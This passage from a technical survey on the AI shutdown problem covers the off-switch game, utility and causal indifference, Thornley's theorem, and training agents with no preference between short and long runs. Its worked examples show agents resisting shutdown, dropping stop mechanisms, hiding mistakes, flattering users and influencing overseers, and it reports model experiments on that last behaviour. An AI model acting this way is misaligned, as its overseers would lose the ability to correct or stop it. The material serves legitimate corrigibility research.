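The same argument works for any distribution. If the action is worth $v$, a rational human's decision yields $v$ or 0, whichever is larger. That is at least as good as acting, which yields $v$, and at least as good as switching off, which yields 0. Averaging over the possible values gives

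$$\mathbb{E}[\max(V, 0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[V],\, 0).$$

Waiting is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could be good and could be bad. Its advantage over the best alternative is

$$\Delta = \min\{\,\mathbb{E}[\max(V,0)],\ \mathbb{E}[\max(-V,0)]\,\}.$$

In the example, the advantage of waiting is the smaller of 2.4 and 2.0. A machine that would otherwise act gains 2.0 by waiting, because the human blocks the bad actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the value of information, since the human's decision reveals whether $V$ is positive. The advantage remains as long as the machine has any doubt, but it shrinks as the machine becomes more confident. If the probability of +4 were 0.95, acting would be worth 3.55 and waiting 3.8.

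The result depends on the arrow from $V$ to $H$. Suppose the switch instead trips at random, and the action goes ahead with probability $q$. Waiting is then worth $0.4q$, which is never more than acting is worth.

The machine's incentive to ask also depends on how it handles its uncertainty. In many decision problems, an agent that is unsure of its reward can use the average reward and behave exactly as before. This works only if the agent can't learn more about the reward. In the off-switch game, a machine that used the average would treat the action as worth 0.4 for certain and see nothing to gain from asking.

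### Humans who make mistakes

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is worth

$$0.6 \times 4 \times (1-e) - 0.4 \times 5 \times e = 2.4 - 4.4e.$$

This is more than the 0.4 the machine gets from acting, but only while $e$ is below about 0.45. A more confident machine tolerates fewer mistakes. If it is 95% sure that the action is good, it stops waiting once $e$ passes about 0.06. Not waiting is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

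Their own model of error assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The human allows an action worth $V$ with probability

$$\pi(V) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-V/\beta}},$$

where the $e$ on the right is the mathematical constant and a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable human. If $\beta = 2$, she blocks the good action 12% of the time and allows the bad one 8% of the time, so waiting is worth about 1.96. If $\beta$ is extremely large, she is in effect tossing a coin, and waiting is worth 0.2. For a machine whose beliefs about $V$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting is

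$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(V)] - |\mu|\,P(C).$$

Here $\pi'$, the slope of $\pi$, measures how closely her decisions follow the action's value, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. The second term is the machine's expected loss if she overruled it at random.

An artificially uncertain machine is bad at choosing which action to propose, so the formula is not a reason to make the machine as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human did best when the machine's uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty strengthened the incentive to wait but lowered the value of the outcome, and the loss was steeper when the machine had more actions to choose from.

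Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumptions about normal distributions and the shape of human error. They show that the machine's best choice depends on only five numbers: the probability $p_+$ that the action is good, its average value $v_+$ when good and $v_-$ when bad, and the probabilities $r_+$ and $r_-$ that the human decides correctly in each case. With $p_- = 1 - p_+$, waiting is worth

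$$p_+\, r_+\, v_+ + p_-\,(1 - r_-)\,v_-.$$

(The printed theorem has $r_-$ in place of $1 - r_-$, but the proof has the correct version.) Acting beats waiting when the good actions that the human wrongly blocks are worth more than the harm she prevents. The table applies the formula to the example, where acting is worth 0.4.

| Human | Good actions allowed | Bad actions allowed | Value of waiting |
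|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 100% | 0% | 2.4 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 0.4 |
| Refuses almost everything | 10% | 0% | 0.24 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0.2 |

If a human's only mistake is to approve bad actions, the machine never does worse by waiting for her decision than by acting, whatever the payoffs and probabilities. A human who approves everything is useless as a safeguard, but she gives the machine no reason to bypass her, because waiting gives the same result as acting. An overcautious human does give it a reason, because she blocks some good actions.

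### A machine with the wrong model

All of these calculations use the machine's beliefs. If those beliefs are wrong, the machine may act when waiting would be much better. Suppose the action is still bad 40% of the time, but the machine is 99% sure that it is good. It then values acting at 3.91 and waiting at $3.96 - 4.01e$. If it thinks people make mistakes 2% of the time ($e = 0.02$), it acts. The human gets 0.4 on average instead of the 2.3 she would have got if it had waited.

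An error in the reward model can be worse, because the human's instructions may then have no effect at all. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a machine chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which of the two values is correct. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, in which case the machine counts the −50 as +54. A faulty machine calculates that the risky option is better in both cases, so it takes that option whatever she tells it.

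The loss of 50 occurs in 5% of games and lowers the average by 2.5. The other games add at most 2 each, so the average is negative whatever the human does. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty machine has no reason to follow it. If the designers hard-code the machine to stop when told, the human can ask for the safe option, then order a shutdown if the machine ignores her. This gives 1 with a working machine and 0 with a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty machine can avoid the situation in which the hard-coded switch works, it will, and the average is negative again.

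The theorem by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues does not cover these cases because it assumes that the machine's beliefs about the human's preferences are correct. Carey argues that this assumption is at odds with the purpose of a shutdown button, which is there in case every other safeguard has failed. It would be safer for shutdown to depend on one small, verified piece of code than on a complete and error-free model of what people value.

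### When each side knows something different

The original game also assumes that the human's decision is the machine's only source of information about $V$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources might disable its switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide. In the example, a machine that could work out $V$ from the user's old messages would get 2.4 without asking her, which is more than it would get by asking if she made any mistakes.

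In practice, each side usually knows something that the other does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies this case with a perfectly rational human. In its main example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the payoff from running the code. The payoff from not running it is 0.

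| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits. With version 1.0, the user faces +3 or −5, so she stops it. With version 2.0, she faces −1 or +5, so she allows it. The average payoff is $(-1+5)/4 = 1$.

They can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks permission only when the code is modern. The user then knows that a request means modern code, so she allows it on version 2.0 and stops it on version 1.0. The average is $(3 - 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75$, the highest they can achieve without talking to each other. The assistant therefore bypasses a rational user when the code is legacy, even though it has the same utility function as she does.

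Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always wait, at no loss, if the human already knows everything relevant that it has observed. If the assistant knows everything relevant that she has observed, it never needs to wait. It might seem to follow that telling the human more would make an assistant wait more often, but this is false. In a variant with three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two types of code, the payoffs are as follows:

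| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the assistant to always wait, and the average payoff is 1. If she sees the whole number, the best plan is for it to run type A code without asking and wait only with type B. She can then block the one very bad combination and allow the other type B cases, which raises the average payoff to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the assistant always waited.

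Communication has similarly mixed effects. If the assistant in the first example could tell the user which code it had, it could always wait, and they would get $(3+5)/4 = 2$. But when the assistant can send only a limited number of different messages, allowing one more can make it defer less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which one extra message changes the assistant's best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting. The extra message lets the pair avoid more bad outcomes, but only if the assistant decides some cases alone.

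Garber and colleagues argue that these policies may be harmful even though they maximise the human's payoff, because a payoff function may leave out some of what she cares about, such as a wish to be asked. They also consider a human who infers nothing from the assistant's decision to ask her. Giving such a person more information can make the outcome worse, so an assistant may have an incentive to keep her less informed. It is unclear how often games like these occur in real use.

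### Learning preferences before deciding

In the original game, the machine starts with a belief about $V$, and the model leaves out how it formed that belief. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model this step in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. A signalling game has a sender with private information and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. Here the human sends comparisons, such as preferring one amount of butter in a risotto to another. The machine uses them to estimate her utility function, then chooses to carry out a new proposal, keep to the status quo or let her decide.

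The results agree with the original game. If the human is rational, deferring to her is never worse than the alternatives. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the machine defers only if it is uncertain enough about her utility. Benavoli and colleagues tested this in 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons. Machines that estimated a range of possible utility functions sometimes deferred, but a machine that kept only the most likely function never did. It had no uncertainty about her utility, so deferring could only introduce mistakes.

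Asking may also take up the human's time. If the human values that time at $c$ points, waiting in the main example is worth $2.4 - c$, and the machine acts without asking when $c$ is above 2. A machine with no uncertainty gains nothing from asking, so it bypasses even a rational human whenever $c$ is above 0.

People can also look irrational when they are not. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon consider a human who judges options by two standards. One option scores 9.1 and 8.88, and another scores 9.47 and 3.05. Neither is better on both standards, so she may have no preference between them. If the machine makes her choose, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow.

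A machine that assumes she has a single utility function will treat these reversals as errors. In the main example, if its estimate of her error rate rises above 0.45, it stops asking her, even though she has made no mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues point out that the comparisons used to train language models usually force people to choose in this way. They propose letting people say that they cannot rank two options, and having the machine learn several utility functions. With these changes, the machine again has no reason to prefer acting alone when the human is rational. But the theory no longer always identifies a best choice, because the machine may be unable to rank its own options.

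### Would the machine want an answer?

The argument for waiting resembles I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by conditioning. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that advanced AI systems may not satisfy these assumptions, and also rejects the assumption that the machine has perfect access to the human's preferences.

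Designers might deliberately build a machine that doesn't maximise expected utility. Many people give extra weight to bad outcomes and may want their assistants to do the same. Such an agent can rationally avoid information, because it gives extra weight to the chance that the evidence will mislead it. One rule of this kind starts with the utility of the worst possible outcome and adds each successive improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. In the main example, a machine using this rule waits only if the human's error rate is below about 0.23, and otherwise switches itself off. An expected-utility maximiser would wait at error rates up to 0.45. The cautious machine's failure to wait does no damage here, but it could if switching off were dangerous.

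Neth next questions the assumption that the machine is certain it will update correctly. Exact conditioning is too slow to compute in many realistic problems, so a machine would have to approximate it. A sufficiently advanced machine would also realise that its hardware or software could fail. If it gives any nonzero probability to updating incorrectly, it should refuse free information in some situations. This objection is weaker against the original game, because the machine there hands the decision to the human and only has to do what she says. It matters more for a machine that listens to her answer and then decides for itself.

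An assistant that reasons perfectly might still mishear its user. Neth describes an assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book a hotel for a user, Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40. Asking her is worth 40.5, because she would accept 90% of the time, with an average value of 45. If a noisy line turns "yes" into "no", or the reverse, with probability $g$, asking is worth $40.5 - 41g$. Rob should book without asking once $g$ exceeds about 1.2%, even though Alice never makes a mistake.

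A misheard answer affects the calculation in the same way as human error. This objection is probably the most relevant of the three to ordinary systems, because it requires only a confident machine and a slightly unreliable channel, not an unusual decision rule. Neth also notes that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility, though the paper assumes it for the sake of argument.

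### Ranking safety above the task

If uncertainty doesn't reliably make a machine wait, designers could reward waiting directly. Benavoli and colleagues' second paper gives shutdown instructions absolute priority over any amount of success at the task. This responds to Elliott Thornley's theorem that an agent capable enough to be useful will often have an incentive to prevent or cause its own shutdown. Nayebi's five ranked scores, described earlier, achieve something similar with ordinary numbers.

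The highest-ranked score is +1 if the assistant waits for approval and −1 if it acts alone or switches itself off. Suppose this score has a weight of 40 and the task has a weight of 1. In the main example, acting without approval then loses 80 points on the first score compared with waiting, and gains at most 4 on the task. The remaining weights are set so that the other scores can't make up the difference. The proof that the assistant waits in a single round therefore follows almost directly from the reward, and doesn't depend on what the assistant believes about $V$, how often the human makes mistakes, or which of them knows what. Garber and colleagues' counterexamples no longer apply, because the assistant isn't trying to find the best way to divide decisions between itself and the user.

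However, it waits even when waiting is harmful. If the human is wrong 60% of the time, waiting is worth −0.24, compared with 0.4 for acting and 0 for switching off. Nayebi's proof that people benefit therefore depends on the assumptions of vigilance and caution from the previous section.

The designers must also be able to measure each score. The truthfulness score is +1 only if everything the assistant says is true, so somebody has to check its statements against the facts. If the checkers make mistakes, training may reward the assistant for saying what the checkers believe, which is the problem Friedl and colleagues identified. Nayebi accepts that learning accurate scores is the main remaining task.

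Nayebi extends the guarantee to agents that act over many rounds and create copies of themselves, provided that the copies inherit the same scores. But the theorem's conditions hold only if the agent values each round less than a ninth as much as the one before, because the smallest safety margin is always less than a quarter of the largest possible score for a round. These conditions exclude any agent that plans ahead in the ordinary sense. The guarantee that people benefit over many rounds is narrower still, because it requires every safe round to bring the highest possible task utility and allows no error in the learned scores or the agent's planning.

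Someone might also tamper with the agent and replace its scores. Nayebi proves that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary modified agent will ever break the rules, because such a method would also solve the halting problem. That problem asks whether any given computer program will eventually stop, and no general method can solve it. A statistical check is feasible over a fixed number of steps, but it doesn't cover what the agent will do afterwards.

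## Objectives that ignore the agent's influence on shutdown

Nayebi's assistant waits for approval because waiting earns the largest reward. Designers could instead leave the task reward unchanged and remove anything the agent could gain by influencing its own shutdown. Utility indifference does this by compensating the agent whenever someone asks it to stop. Causal indifference scores each plan under two interventions, one that sets the request to "carry on" and one that sets it to "stop". A more recent proposal trains the agent to have no preference between a short run and a long one.

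An example shows how the first two differ. An assistant has a task worth 10 points. It loses 1 point if it keeps its stop mechanism in working order, and it cannot stop without the mechanism. The user asks it to stop 20% of the time. The assistant can hide its mistakes from her, which loses it another point but lowers the chance of a stop request to 5%. As in the earlier shutdown model, $H=0$ is a request to stop. The assistant receives the task reward $R^N$ if no request comes and the shutdown reward $R^S$ if one does. $R^S$ is 0 if the assistant stops and $-k$ if it carries on, with $k=5$.

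| Plan | Uncorrected reward | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the mechanism, hide nothing | 7.2 | 9 | **9** |
| Keep the mechanism, hide mistakes | 7.6 | 8 | 8 |
| Drop the mechanism, hide nothing | 7.0 | **10** | 5 |
| Drop the mechanism, hide mistakes | **8.3** | 9 | 4 |

With the uncorrected reward, the assistant maximizes its expected reward by dropping the mechanism and hiding its mistakes, which yields $0.95 \times 9 - 0.05 \times 5 = 8.3$. Hiding mistakes makes shutdown requests rare, so the penalty for ignoring them hardly reduces the total.

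### Compensation for being stopped

Suppose the designers compensate the assistant for exactly the utility it loses from each request. It then gains nothing by preventing or provoking requests. Stuart Armstrong proposed this method in 2010, and *Human Control* writes it out as an algorithm. Let $\pi_1$ be the agent's policy before the request and $\pi_2$ its policy afterwards.

1. For each $\pi_1$, find the $\pi_2$ that maximises $\mathbb{E}[H R^N + (1-H) R^S]$.
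2. Using that $\pi_2$, calculate the compensation $f(\pi_1) = \mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H=1] - \mathbb{E}[R^S \mid H=0]$.
3. Choose the policies that maximise $\mathbb{E}[H R^N + (1-H)(R^S + f(\pi_1))]$.

(The printed algorithm has $R^N$ in place of $R^S$ in the last step, but the compensation works only with $R^S$.)

If the assistant keeps the mechanism, the compensation is $9 - 0 = 9$, so it gets 9 whether or not the user asks it to stop. If it drops the mechanism, the compensation is $10 - (-5) = 15$, so it gets $-5 + 15 = 10$ after a request, the same as without one. The compensation cancels the penalty for failing to stop, so a larger $k$ makes no difference. In general, the score in step 3 simplifies to $\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H=1]$, so the agent plans as though no request will come. It therefore has no reason to hide its mistakes, but it also has no reason to give up reward to keep a mechanism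 that is used only after a request. For the same reason, it may create other agents that ignore requests to stop.

This assumption distorts ordinary planning too. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, points out that such an agent will make long-term investments even when it will almost certainly be shut down before they pay off. For example, it chooses 3 points tomorrow over 1 point today even if it has a 90% chance of being switched off tonight.

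Conditioning on $H=1$ creates a further problem, which Soares and colleagues called managing the news. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the task is worth 10 or 4. If the assistant arranges for a stop request to arrive whenever the task is worth 4, every task without a request is worth 10. The assistant's compensated score rises from 7 to 10, although the tasks are no better than before.

### Planning for both answers

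Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, replaces conditioning with intervention. The agent chooses the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R^N \mid \mathrm{do}(H=1)] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[R^S \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)].$$

The objective requires each plan to do well in both cases and ignores the agent's effect on which case occurs. It is therefore a path-specific objective that leaves out the path from the early decision to the request. In the coin example, $\mathrm{do}(H=1)$ leaves the coin fair, so the score is 7 whatever the assistant arranges.

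If the assistant keeps the stop mechanism, it scores 9 when told to carry on and 0 when told to stop. If it drops the mechanism, it scores 10 when told to carry on and $-k$ when told to stop. It therefore keeps the mechanism whenever $9 > 10 - k$, that is, when $k > 1$. For the same reason, it has an incentive not to create other agents that would carry on after a request to stop.

Carey and Everitt prove that, with a large enough penalty, each method can produce an agent that stops on request. For utility indifference, the result covers only requests that people actually make, and it requires that every early policy that is best when no request comes still leaves the agent able to stop. The example breaks this condition, because the best such policy drops the mechanism. Causal indifference requires only that some obedient policy exists, and its intervention also covers requests that nobody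 would normally make.

Both proofs also assume that the resulting agent leaves the human vigilant, meaning that she asks it to stop when she should, but neither objective rewards the agent for this. Suppose the assistant could report a fault in its work but would lose 0.1 points for doing so. The report might lead the user to stop it, but causal indifference fixes her decision in each half of the calculation, so the assistant scores 8.9 if it reports the fault and 9 if it stays silent.

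An agent may also mislead the user for some other reason. Suppose flattery adds 0.5 to the task reward because she enjoys the conversation more, but also makes her less likely to ask the assistant to stop when she should. Both methods ignore the effect on her request but count the 0.5, so the assistant flatters her and then obeys whatever she asks. Carey and Everitt construct such a case, in which the human's average utility is −0.25, while an agent that was always off would have given her 0.

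### Thornley's theorem

Elliott Thornley argues in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) that denying advanced agents every means of resisting shutdown would be difficult and would make them less useful, since they could resist with the same tools they need for their work, such as web browsing and robot limbs. Thornley looks instead for preferences that would give a useful agent no motive to resist, and a theorem shows why such preferences are hard to find.

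In Thorstad's restatement, an agent faces a shutdown button that someone may press. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent the press, which makes it less likely, or press the button itself, which makes it more likely. The theorem makes six assumptions:

1. The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
2. If it likes $X$ at least as much as $Y$, and $Y$ at least as much as $Z$, it likes $X$ at least as much as $Z$.
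3. It likes a higher chance of the better of two prospects at least as much as a lower chance.
4. Moving probability between two prospects that it is indifferent between makes no difference to it.
5. It plans by backward induction, predicting its later choices and using them to evaluate its present options.
6. It does not care in itself whether it has tried to influence the button, only about what follows.

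An agent will reliably try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome it expects with the button unpressed, and will reliably press the button itself if it prefers the outcome it expects with the button pressed. Suppose the agent expects 10 points if it keeps running and 0 if it stops. If the agent leaves the button alone, there is a 20% chance of a press, so it expects an average of 8 points. If interfering lowers that chance to 5%, the average rises to 9.5, so the agent interferes.

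An agent could escape the theorem by having no preference between the two prospects. But if it is exactly indifferent between a short run and a long one, a small improvement to either will give it a preference. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, note that this theorem and several similar ones assume complete preferences, which means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. An agent with incomplete preferences can have a preferential gap, where it has no preference between the two runs and still has none after one of them improves slightly. For example, a person may have no preference between two very different careers, even after a small pay rise in one.

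### No preference between short and long runs

Thornley proposes training agents to have such gaps between every two trajectories of different lengths. A trajectory is a possible course of events, and its length is the time until shutdown. This condition is called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). The agent can still have strong preferences between trajectories of the same length, such as preferring a two-hour run that earns 8 points to one that earns 5. Preference here describes behaviour, so an agent prefers $X$ to $Y$ if it always chooses $X$ when offered both, and it lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

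Thornley argues that this does not mean the agent would choose at random whether to resist shutdown, because real choices are not between fixed lengths. The chance of an early shutdown might be 1% if the agent resists and 99% if it doesn't, but a competent agent treats both lengths as possible in either case. It therefore chooses between lotteries that contain the same lengths with different probabilities.

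Thornley next assumes that a competent agent will not give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them. If an ice cream shop picks your free flavour by spinning a wheel, and you have no preference among the flavours, you would not pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel. Applied to shutdown, this assumption gives a property called neutrality. The agent chooses one option over another if the first is at least as good for every possible length of time before shutdown, and better for some length, regardless of how the options affect the probabilities of those lengths.

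Thornley's example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip and then has a 90% chance of being switched off. If it resists, it doesn't make that paperclip, but the chance of shutdown falls to 10%. Either way, it makes two paperclips later if it survives. An ordinary maximiser resists because resisting yields 1.8 paperclips on average, while allowing shutdown yields 1.2. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each outcome. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip rather than 0 if it is switched off, and 3 rather than 2 if it survives, so it allows shutdown.

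Neutrality gives no answer when one option is better for a short run and another for a long run. With some further assumptions, Thornley derives a stronger rule, Neutrality+, that covers these cases. If $u_l(X)$ is the expected utility of option $X$ given that the run has length $l$, the two kinds of agent maximise

$$\text{ordinary: } \sum_l P(l \mid X)\, u_l(X), \qquad\qquad \text{Neutrality+: } \sum_l u_l(X).$$

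The second sum leaves out the option's effect on how long the agent runs. Such an agent can still invest. If one option earns \$1 now and nothing later, and another earns nothing now and \$3 later, the sums are $1+1=2$ and $0+3=3$, so it invests. By adjusting the scale of utility for each length, designers can also make it act as if long runs were likely or unlikely, but it cannot act as if its own choices changed those probabilities. Thornley compares it to a person who is certain that nothing they do will affect their chance of dying at any moment.

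### When a neutral agent still escapes shutdown

The argument works only if resisting shutdown requires the agent to give something up. Thornley thinks it almost always does, since resisting takes time, energy or computing power. But in the example at the start of this section, the agent loses a point by keeping the stop mechanism. Dropping the mechanism saves that point whether the run is short or long, and neutrality rules out giving up points to keep shutdown possible as well as to avoid it. A neutral agent therefore drops the mechanism, just as a utility-indifferent agent does.

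Thornley discusses a related case in which an agent builds a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button because that happens to be the most convenient site. Thornley suggests having several independent ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident. People would have to maintain the stop mechanism themselves or train the agent to value it within runs of every length. Thornley is less worried about the agent creating other agents that resist shutdown, because exact copies would also be neutral, and making a capable agent that isn't neutral would probably require a separate training process, which people could watch for.

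An agent may also treat surviving an attempted shutdown as evidence of its own power. In a variant of the paperclip example, it expects to make 10 paperclips if it resists and survives. The sums are $1+3=4$ for allowing shutdown and $0+10=10$ for resisting, so Neutrality+ favours resisting. Thornley replies that surviving after hardly any resistance would be even stronger evidence of power. If the agent expected to make 11 paperclips in that case, it would prefer to resist feebly, which might raise its chance of survival by only 0.01 percentage points. Thornley also expects the effect to fade as agents learn how powerful they are.

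Neutral agents can also manage the news. Thornley describes an agent that could build a robot in advance to protect it from shutdown if a coin toss goes well. The agent's expected earnings given a short run are \$2 with or without the robot. Given a long run, the robot raises them from \$2.50 to \$3.33, because the toss went well in a larger share of the long runs. If the robot costs \$1, the agent doesn't build it. But with equal scales for the two lengths, it would build any robot that cost less than about \$0.42. Thornley proposes making such commitments expensive and relying on the agent to use the cheapest method available, which will probably be easy to notice.

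### Training an agent to randomise

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), a reward function for POST. They tested it on simple agents in a gridworld, a small simulated board. The agent collects coins before shutdown, which it can delay by pressing a button.

It plays the same board many times in a row, without remembering its earlier rounds. In round $i$, a coin of value $c$ earns the reward

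$$\lambda^{\,a - (i-1)/n}\;\frac{c}{m}.$$

Here $m$ is the most the agent could collect in a run of its chosen length, $n$ is the number of lengths available, $a$ is the number of times it has already chosen this length, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by $m$ removes the advantage of long runs, since collecting everything earns the same share in a run of any length. The first factor penalises repetition. If $\lambda$ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the short run in both of its first two rounds, collecting everything earns 0.9 in another short run and 1.11 in a long one. An agent with a memory would alternate between the lengths, but an agent without one does best by choosing each length with equal probability and then collecting as much as it can.

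Two measures record whether training has worked:

$$\text{neutrality} = -\sum_l P(l)\log_2 P(l), \qquad \text{usefulness} = \sum_l P(l)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[C \mid l]}{\max \mathbb{E}[C \mid l]},$$

where $C$ is the value of the coins collected. With two lengths, neutrality is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. Usefulness is the average share it collects of what was available in the time it had. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises the DReST reward over more than one round also maximises both measures.

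Cullen and colleagues tested whether the result holds on boards the agent has never seen. They trained neural networks on 976 boards with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 others. They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 multiple-choice descriptions of similar boards and tested it on 1,000 more with higher coin values. The default agents received the value of their coins as reward.

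| Agent | Usefulness in tests | Neutrality in tests |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, default | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, default | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |
| Language model, default | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Language model, DReST | 1.000 | 0.966 |

A neutrality of 0.75 means choosing one length about 79% of the time and the other 21%. The networks trained with DReST were more useful than the default networks on the new boards, although the default networks did better on the training boards. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice kept the agents from fitting the training boards too closely. Replaying each board 32 times did not noticeably slow learning for these networks, but the language model took much longer to reach full usefulness. A later post, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, describes fine-tuning two larger language models, Qwen3-8B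 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the same reward.

These results show that training can make agents choose randomly between run lengths. The only direct evidence on whether this leads agents to allow shutdown is mixed. In 100 further prompts, the language model could choose to influence a human overseer. Influencing the overseer gave a higher expected reward but reduced oversight, while the alternative kept the oversight and gave a higher reward for any given run length. The default model influenced the overseer 91% of the time, and the DReST model did so 47% of the time.

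That is a large reduction, but a neutral agent should never have influenced the overseer, because the alternative was better at every run length. The 47% rate is close to a coin toss, so the model may have learned to randomise whenever a choice affects how long it runs, which Thornley's argument about lotteries is supposed to rule out. Cullen and colleagues leave testing Neutrality+ in uncertain environments to future work.

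### Would an agent want to stop once asked?

Thorstad doubts that the theorem shows shutdown to be a serious problem. The theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. A dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk would rather eat it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might generally prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once asked.

Thorstad gives two reasons why a request to stop could change an agent's preference. First, as in the off-switch game, the request is evidence that something is wrong. Suppose the agent expects 10 points from carrying on, with a 1% chance of a catastrophe that it values at −500. Carrying on is worth 4.9, so the agent would rather continue. If a request raises the chance of catastrophe to 5%, carrying on is worth −15.5, and the agent would rather stop. Second, an agent that cares about people's wishes may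 object to defying a request, whatever the consequences. Such an agent would violate the theorem's sixth assumption, because it would care whether it had tried to interfere with the button after being told to stop.

The first reason applies only if the agent sees the catastrophe as bad. To an agent that values only paperclips, a warning about human deaths is no reason to stop unless the deaths would reduce the number of paperclips. Thorstad accepts that such indifference would restore the problem, but argues that those who worry about shutdown must show that agents are likely to be indifferent in this way. Thornley has argued that it would be hard to build agents that always do what people want. Thorstad replies that this falls far short of showing that the agents we build would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

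The case for POST does not depend on showing that such agents are likely. Cullen and colleagues describe it as a backstop, meant to keep agents from resisting shutdown even if training has given them the wrong goals. Its value depends on whether it is easier to instil than good goals, and they acknowledge that it might be just as hard. Thornley expects it to be easier, because the length of a run is easy to observe and so easy to reward accurately, whereas people often misjudge whether an agent has done what they wanted. No experiment has yet compared the two.

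### The cost of ignoring one's own influence

Thorstad's second objection is that a neutral agent can perform much worse than an ordinary one. On a board with a coin worth 2 in a short run and one worth 4 in a long run, an ordinary agent presses the delay button every time and collects 4, while a neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 3. If the second coin were worth 100, the averages would be 100 and 51, and the gap grows without limit as that coin becomes more valuable. Both agents still get a perfect usefulness score in every case, because the measure compares each run only with others of the same length.

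Thorstad likens the neutral agent to a person who refuses to pay taxes because, whether or not they end up in jail, they will be better off with the money. This ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley had already considered a similar case, in which someone demands \$10 to protect your parked car. Refusing looks better whether or not the windscreen ends up broken, but it makes a broken windscreen more likely. Refusing is a mistake only because you would rather pay and have an intact windscreen than keep the money and have a broken one. A POST agent doesn't prefer a long run to a short one, so by its own standards it makes no mistake. This is a defence of the agent's consistency, whereas Thorstad objects that the people using it lose something they value.

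Cullen and colleagues concede that the total value of the coins is closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness. They don't use it as their measure because an agent would have to prefer longer runs to score well on it, and such an agent might resist shutdown. Thornley answers that neutral agents in real use will choose between lotteries, so they won't waste half their opportunities by tossing a coin.

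That removes the loss in Thorstad's example, but another remains in a case Thornley describes, where an agent earns money for its user. The agent can work honestly for \$1 or steal \$2, and it earns another \$100 if it keeps running afterwards. It has a 99% chance of continuing if it works honestly and a 1% chance if it steals. The user gains \$100 on average from honest work and \$3 from theft. A neutral agent makes the same comparison that led the paperclip agent to accept shutdown. It steals, because \$2 is better than \$1 if it gets shut down and \$102 is better than \$101 if it doesn't.

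The agent is reckless about only some kinds of danger. Designers can define a run's length by when the agent receives a shutdown signal, so that being destroyed by a car does not shorten a robot's run. The robot will then wait for a gap in the traffic, because being hit would lower its utility for a run of the same length.

For dangers that do lead to shutdown, Thornley relies on people correcting the agent afterwards. A reckless agent still lets people switch it off, and they can then retrain it to dislike stealing. If that lowers the value of the theft from 2 to 0, honest work becomes better for both lengths. Developers would need to get only POST right at the first attempt, and could correct the agent's other goals over many attempts. This approach is reasonable when the first mistake is a \$2 theft, but it offers less protection when a single reckless act does irreversible harm before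 anyone can press the button.

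## Calculating the value of one's own choice

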